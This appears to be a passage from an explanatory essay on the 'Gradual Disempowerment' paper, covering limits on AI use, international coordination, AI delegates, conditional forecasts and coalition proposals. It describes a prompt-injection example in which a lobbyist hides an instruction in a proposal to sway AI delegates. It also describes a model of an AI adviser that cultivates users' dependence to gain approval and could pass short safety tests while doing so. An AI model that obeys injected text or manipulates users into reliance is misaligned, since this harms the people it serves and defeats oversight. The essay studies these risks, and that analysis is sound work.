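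Some people who accept the paper's whole diagnosis think that all known options look horrible. They argue that restricting the use of AI is harder than halting its development, because a halt has to bind only a small number of laboratories, while limits on use have to bind every company and government office. On this view, anyone who considers a halt impossible should expect the limits to fail too. That seems right about limits that must hold everywhere. However, minimum-wage laws achieve much of their purpose despite many violations, and an oversight rule that most hospitals and courts obeyed would still keep many people in positions where they could refuse.

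### Competition between countries

The limits are also called stopgaps because they need wide adoption. If two economies start at the same size, and one restricts AI and grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 8%, the unrestricted economy will be about 2.6 times as large after twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies could belong to the countries whose people have the least influence. A country might give up less growth by protecting only the jobs that give people the most leverage, such as judge, police officer and soldier. But military rivalry makes requiring human soldiers one of the most disadvantageous restrictions for a country to adopt.

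Britain is currently attempting international coordination. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government is prioritising this over a dedicated domestic AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

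The compact would be a start on oversight, but its measures deal with AI systems that malfunction or escape control. A country could adopt all of them and still replace its clerks, officials and police with AI that followed instructions exactly. G20 declarations are also not legally binding, and the United States or China, both members, could weaken the text.

Taxes would face opposition too. Irwin and colleagues note that when European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with retaliatory tariffs. They suggest a group of willing countries act together, as the European Union did with its data-protection law. Such a bloc could maintain a tax on AI sold within its borders, because companies would not want to lose the market. Limiting its own use of AI while rivals advanced would be harder, unless AI made agreements between rivals easier to reach and enforce.

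### Whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad

All these limits have drawbacks, and one objection is that they would guard against an outcome that could be good. The aristocracy lost much of its power as industry grew, and few people regret it. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AI systems with goals of their own might likewise trade peacefully with humans, who could live off what they own under the protection of the law, much as retired people do now. The AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, in which case a policy that put human power first would resemble one that put the aristocracy's power first.

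Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if living standards did not fall, people would lose the ability to direct resources towards their own chosen ends, which would be "an enormous loss of human potential". This is a good argument for anyone who values human self-government, but it will not persuade someone who thinks AI systems might choose equally worthwhile ends. For Douglas, whether to welcome AI as humanity's successor is a moral question largely outside the paper's scope.

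The objection is weaker on the practical side. The law protected aristocrats' land partly because merchants and manufacturers also owned property and wanted the same protection. AI systems might have no such stake in human property rights. People could also trade only while they had something to offer, and their investments would have to keep pace with those AI systems managed for themselves. On the moral side, nobody yet knows whether AI systems have interests. People who keep their influence can still share it once they know more, but they may be unable to regain it if they lose it and AI systems turn out to feel nothing.

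## Strengthening human influence and aligning whole systems

Limits on AI are mostly temporary measures, so people also need ways to keep their influence once those limits stop working. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, AI delegates, institutions that would survive human obsolescence, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Several of these proposals use AI to help people keep up with AI, so they work only if people have access to that help and can rely on it.

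### Faster democracy and readable laws

A parliament can spend a year on a law about a technology that changes every few months. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public studies a question and recommends an answer, are also slow and include few people. AI could help by mediating larger discussions. For example, an AI system called the Habermas Machine drafts group statements from participants' opinions and criticisms. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for this kind of help because in-person meetings cannot reach whole populations and well-designed online discussion can achieve comparable results.

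Kulveit and colleagues also want AI systems or their outputs to meet high standards of understandability, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own. Suppose AI drafts a benefits code of 3,000 pages, and a second AI system tells each claimant which rule applies. The claimant gets an answer but cannot check it. A code of 30 pages would fit unusual cases less well, but a claimant could read it and argue with an official about what it means. Because understandability involves trade-offs like this, governments and companies will be tempted to drop the requirement, as with other limits on AI.

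"Gradual Disempowerment" devotes a single line to its proposal to make institutions robust to human obsolescence. The proposal is hard to carry out because many existing safeguards depend on people who can refuse an order. As a possible substitute, Duvenaud has suggested that societies could treat the principles loaded into AI systems as seriously as national constitutions, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview. A police AI system might then refuse to break up a lawful protest, as some officers would. This would work only if the system's principles were about as hard to amend as a constitution and outsiders could check which version the police were running.

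### What an AI delegate does

A delegate takes in a person's views, usually from an interview, and any instructions on how to argue. It then contributes to a decision, for example with an argument, a vote or an offer. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where each user's agent interviews them and then deliberates while they are away. The user can inspect and correct the result at any time. Unlike a mediator, which still needs everyone to be present, a delegate could attend hundreds of consultations that its user would never have time to read about.

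A delegate can fail because it misunderstands its user or because someone else manipulates it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) treats accurate representation as the first requirement for "digital twins" of citizens. It also studies prompt injection, in which text an AI system reads changes what it does. For example, a lobbyist might hide an instruction to support a proposal in the proposal's text. Misleading leaflets already influence voters, but one hidden instruction might work on every delegate built on the same model.

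Anthis and colleagues, who work at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tested delegates with 746 people in the United States. Participants had to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Everyone tried three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people.
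- In the delegate process, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the debate.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for delegates and 6.1 for the single AI. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between direct discussion and delegates. Participants also reconsidered their own budgets slightly more when they argued for themselves, changing them by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when they used a delegate.

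These ratings show that many people would accept a delegate, at least for a low-stakes budget. They are weaker evidence about whether delegates protect anyone's interests, because participants never faced other humans, let alone opponents with a strong reason to win. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

Anthis and colleagues came closer to measuring influence in a separate experiment with 5,947 debates among agents for simulated people. They compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group splits it equally, 20% of the money has gone to the wrong place by that person's standards, so the similarity is 80. Similarity rose when people told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerated numbers also helped, but less than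 honest ones. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5, and less if they were built on Mistral Large.

The experimenters assigned all these features at random, so the differences are unlikely to reflect who had the better case. A person with a stubborn delegate and a good model would get more of the budget than an equally deserving neighbour. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not tested this, and the limit would not address differences between models.

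Duvenaud worries that the state itself would create such differences. In Wiblin's summary, governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest, and will keep the most capable models for themselves. A government could honestly cite security, since a system that can coordinate a million protesters might also coordinate an attack. Citizens' AI delegates could then handle minor matters such as parking disputes, but would be outmatched in any serious conflict with the state. Openly published models would make the restriction harder to enforce, though the state might still have far more computing power to run its own.

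### How an adviser can gain control

A capable and accurate delegate could still weaken the person it serves. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August 2026, Adam Oberman of McGill University models an AI system that can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

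next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0 and η is 0.1, reliance rises to 0.28. A driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions might stop checking after a few months and be unable to find the way alone after a year, even though the driver's goals have not changed and no single direction did any harm.

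Oberman then assumes that the adviser is rewarded for approval, and that people who rely on it more approve of it more. In his numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less useful. It also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds about 0.01 of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round's approval 5% less than the previous round's. With this discount, building reliance at the start of a 15-round session adds about 0.097 of later approval. This is less than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser does better by simply answering. In a 16-round session the gain is about 0.102, which is enough to make building dependence the better choice for the adviser.

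The adviser's character is the same in the fifteenth round and the sixteenth, so a system could pass a safety test in short sessions and still cultivate reliance in longer ones. Checking each message would not help, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person already planned to do.

Two safeguards work in part. A cap on reliance, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much control a person can lose from then on. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Neither safeguard prevents people from losing skills they no longer practise or reverses what has already happened. For example, a later cap will not get back a house that an adviser has talked someone into selling. Frequent wiping also suits delegates poorly, because they need to remember their users to represent them.

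The result comes from a mathematical model, and no one has measured η in a real population. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, which is a large part of the purpose of good advice. Its assumption about approval is plausible, though, because Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

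Kulveit and colleagues also mention conditional prediction markets, which could help people see where a policy leads before they adopt it. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if some event happens, so a price of 45 cents suggests a 45% chance. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless the government adopts a certain policy, so the market can produce a forecast for each policy option.

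Suppose a parliament is considering a law to slow automation. One contract pays if unemployment is below 6% two years after the law passes, and trades at 45 cents. The other pays if unemployment is below 6% two years after parliament rejects the law, and trades at 75 cents. The law looks disastrous. But traders may believe the following:

| Situation (equally likely) | Chance that the law passes | Chance of low unemployment with the law | Chance of low unemployment without it |
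|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoffs are coming | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| No mass layoffs are coming | 10% | 90% | 80% |

The law improves the chance of low unemployment by ten percentage points in both situations, but parliament mostly passes it when layoffs are coming. So if the law passes, the chance of low unemployment is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90%, or 45%. If parliament rejects it, the chance is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 80%, or 75%. Both prices are correct forecasts, but if parliament read them as the effect of the law, it would reject a law that helps.

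Parliament could solve this by letting a coin toss decide. The prices would then be 65 and 55 cents, which would show the true benefit. Few parliaments would agree to that for an important law. Parliament could instead toss the coin in only 1% of cases and count only those contracts, but traders would have little reason to study a contract that was 99% likely to be void.

Duvenaud also mentions training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and testing how well they predict what came next. A model that did well might then be used to forecast the results of present policies. Its forecasts could be wrong in the same way as the market's, because past governments also chose their policies for reasons connected with what happened afterwards. Even accurate forecasts could not settle what people should want.

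### Why more democracy is not enough

Delegates, mediators and markets are all meant to help people get what they want from the state. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even a direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. Films, news and companions partly shape what voters want. If AI systems supply most of these, a government that follows every shift in opinion will also follow the shifts that AI causes.

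Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that as long as human votes matter, there will be strong selection for machines that change voters' minds. He also said that when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users had formed intense relationships with the model that the company could not ignore the outcry. Duvenaud does not count this as disempowerment, since people asked for something and got it. But people did campaign for resources for an AI system without anyone having planned the campaign.

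Churches, newspapers and advertisers have long influenced voters, and few people think this makes voting pointless. But until now, culture could not drift very far from human life because people had to make it and pass it on. That dependence on people is another case of implicit alignment, and more frequent voting does not replace it.

Douglas says that people and their civilisation influence each other. He thinks that looking only at the whole, or only at individuals, misses something. Looking only at the whole can lead someone to think that people *are* the civilisation and so cannot lose control of it, while looking only at individuals can suggest that giving each of them more power is enough. A healthy democracy needs a constitution and courts, but also citizens who want these institutions, partly as a result of living in a democracy. Douglas admits that talk of aligning people to their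 civilisation sounds like totalitarian brainwashing. He hopes for a "friendly Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, that is neither too strong nor absent.

The hard part is distinguishing healthy influence from manipulation. A school that teaches children to value free elections and a chatbot that teaches them to despise elections both change what future voters want, and those voters may be content either way.

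Such questions belong to ecosystem alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues think might draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity theory. Ecologists, for instance, study how a forest stays stable or collapses with nobody in charge. Douglas would also like a mathematical theory that extends game theory to agents made of other agents, as a state is made of citizens. Such a theory should be able to explain why the United States Constitution has not led to the centralisation of power. He suspects that people may have to wait for early, aligned general AI to work out the theory, and warns that a solution could itself set off a scramble for power.

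Kulveit and colleagues also say the field lacks a compelling positive vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. In May 2025, Douglas's main focus was, roughly, looking for futures that are both good and feasible. He wanted researchers to consider whether the best one might be a future without artificial general intelligence.

### AI that works with people

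One of Douglas's more concrete suggestions is to build AI that complements people. Developers compete on benchmark scores, so he proposes benchmarks that score a human and an AI system working together. To score well, a company would have to train its model to ask a question at the right moment, which is harder and more expensive than training it to finish a task alone. He also suggests better interfaces for joint work and more research on how AI use affects people.

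A reader replied that full automation would probably arrive soon anyway, so the benefit would be a short period in which people were more productive. Douglas agreed that full automation is the likely default, but said the period when a human with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable for solving the larger problem. He added that better interfaces might draw some investment away from replacing workers completely. The reader doubted this, because the best way to make AI more helpful to people may be to make it more capable in general, which also brings replacement closer. Another commenter said that automating 90% of a job may capture almost none of the value, so companies have a strong reason to automate the last 10%.

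The critics seem right that complementary AI will do little to delay automation. A company that can replace a worker entirely saves a salary and no longer has to wait for that person's answers. Douglas's stronger point is that complementary AI could help people prepare for automation. A civil servant who works well with AI could spend the years beforehand designing the safeguards that an automated civil service will need.

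### Ammann's path between domination and erosion

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, has since attempted the missing positive vision in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a 2026 essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. She wants to avoid two opposite failures. In the first, one actor, human or AI, becomes strong enough to impose its will on everyone. In the second, nobody dominates, but competition erodes whatever doesn't help actors compete. Gradual disempowerment is her example of the second. A remedy for one failure can worsen the other. For example, a world government could stop the competition, but whoever captured that government would dominate.

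Ammann assumes that AI will improve quickly but without one sudden leap, and that no single actor will dominate for at least a few years. She also thinks existing methods can produce powerful AI systems that are "essentially aligned". She concedes that her plan may not help much if a fast takeoff happens soon.

Her solution is coalitions of humans and AI systems that make agreements that benefit some members and harm none. Suppose noise from a data centre costs 2,000 households $50 a year each, or $100,000, and quieter equipment would cost the company $60,000 a year. If the households paid for the equipment, they would be $40,000 better off together. But if working out the agreement costs each household $30 in time and trouble, the total cost rises to $120,000 and they have no reason to make it. If AI delegates negotiated for $1 per household, the total would be $62,000 and the agreement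 would be worth making.

Economists call such obstacles transaction costs. Ammann divides them into four kinds and lists technology that could reduce each:

| Cost | What might reduce it |
|---|---|
| Finding out what is true | Shared models of the world, prediction markets, sensor networks |
| Working out what one wants | Tools for reflection and group deliberation |
| Reaching an agreement | AI delegates with verifiable limits, rules that resist strategic lying |
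| Checking that others keep it | Secure hardware, tamper-evident sensors, verifiable computation |

The last row matters most for competition between countries. Two governments that would each prefer to keep humans in their armies could agree to do so if each could check on the other. The coalition would spend part of what it gains on defences, such as secure software and early detection of epidemics, which would make attacking it less attractive. The rest would go to health, beauty, exploration and whatever else makes membership worthwhile.

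Ammann also discussed these ideas in *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode published on 7 January 2026. The show notes list AI-supported bargaining, formal guarantees and secure code for critical infrastructure among its topics. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. For example, engineers might prove that a power-grid controller never exceeds a safe load. Such proofs would let people use AI-written software without trusting the AI. However, a proof covers only what the specification includes, and nobody yet knows how to specify that citizens keep their influence.

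Ammann argues that AI systems more powerful than any human would have reason to join such a coalition because they would gain a lot from cooperation, they would lose a lot by attacking a well-defended coalition, and the universe holds so much matter and energy that fighting over Earth would be wasteful. One reader objected that algae grow wherever they can, including in contested water when there is open water elsewhere. This is a good objection to the argument from abundance, since AI systems that expand in every direction could displace the ones that hold back, but it is weaker against the argument from defence.

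Another reader asked what Ammann would do if attack turned out to be easier than defence. In her essay, she acknowledges that there might then be little anyone could do. A commenter gave a more hopeful answer, drawn from the researcher Eric Drexler, that countries could build extensive defences without alarming each other if they could prove that these were purely defensive. If that failed, they might have to restrict the technology together. Others thought that Ammann had neglected tools that help potential partners find each other, and she agreed. They also thought that personal AI agents are only a small part of what could improve coordination.

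The most serious objection in the comments is that Ammann does not account for the "intelligence curse", the argument that powerful actors will stop investing in people once AI does the work. Bargaining helps those who have something to offer. The households in the example had money to pay for quiet, but households without money or legal rights could get nothing, however good their delegate. Ammann acknowledges that efficient bargaining does not guarantee a fair distribution, but replies that if Alice has two units of resources, Bob has one, and both double every year, Bob is always only a year behind.

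That comfort depends on Bob's resources growing as fast as Alice's. If hers double every year and his grow by 10%, after ten years she has 2,048 units and he has about 2.6. Bob is better off, but he can no longer outbid Alice for land or anything else in fixed supply. To keep him influential, a coalition would have to give him a lasting share of the growth and protect that share when he had nothing left to trade for it.
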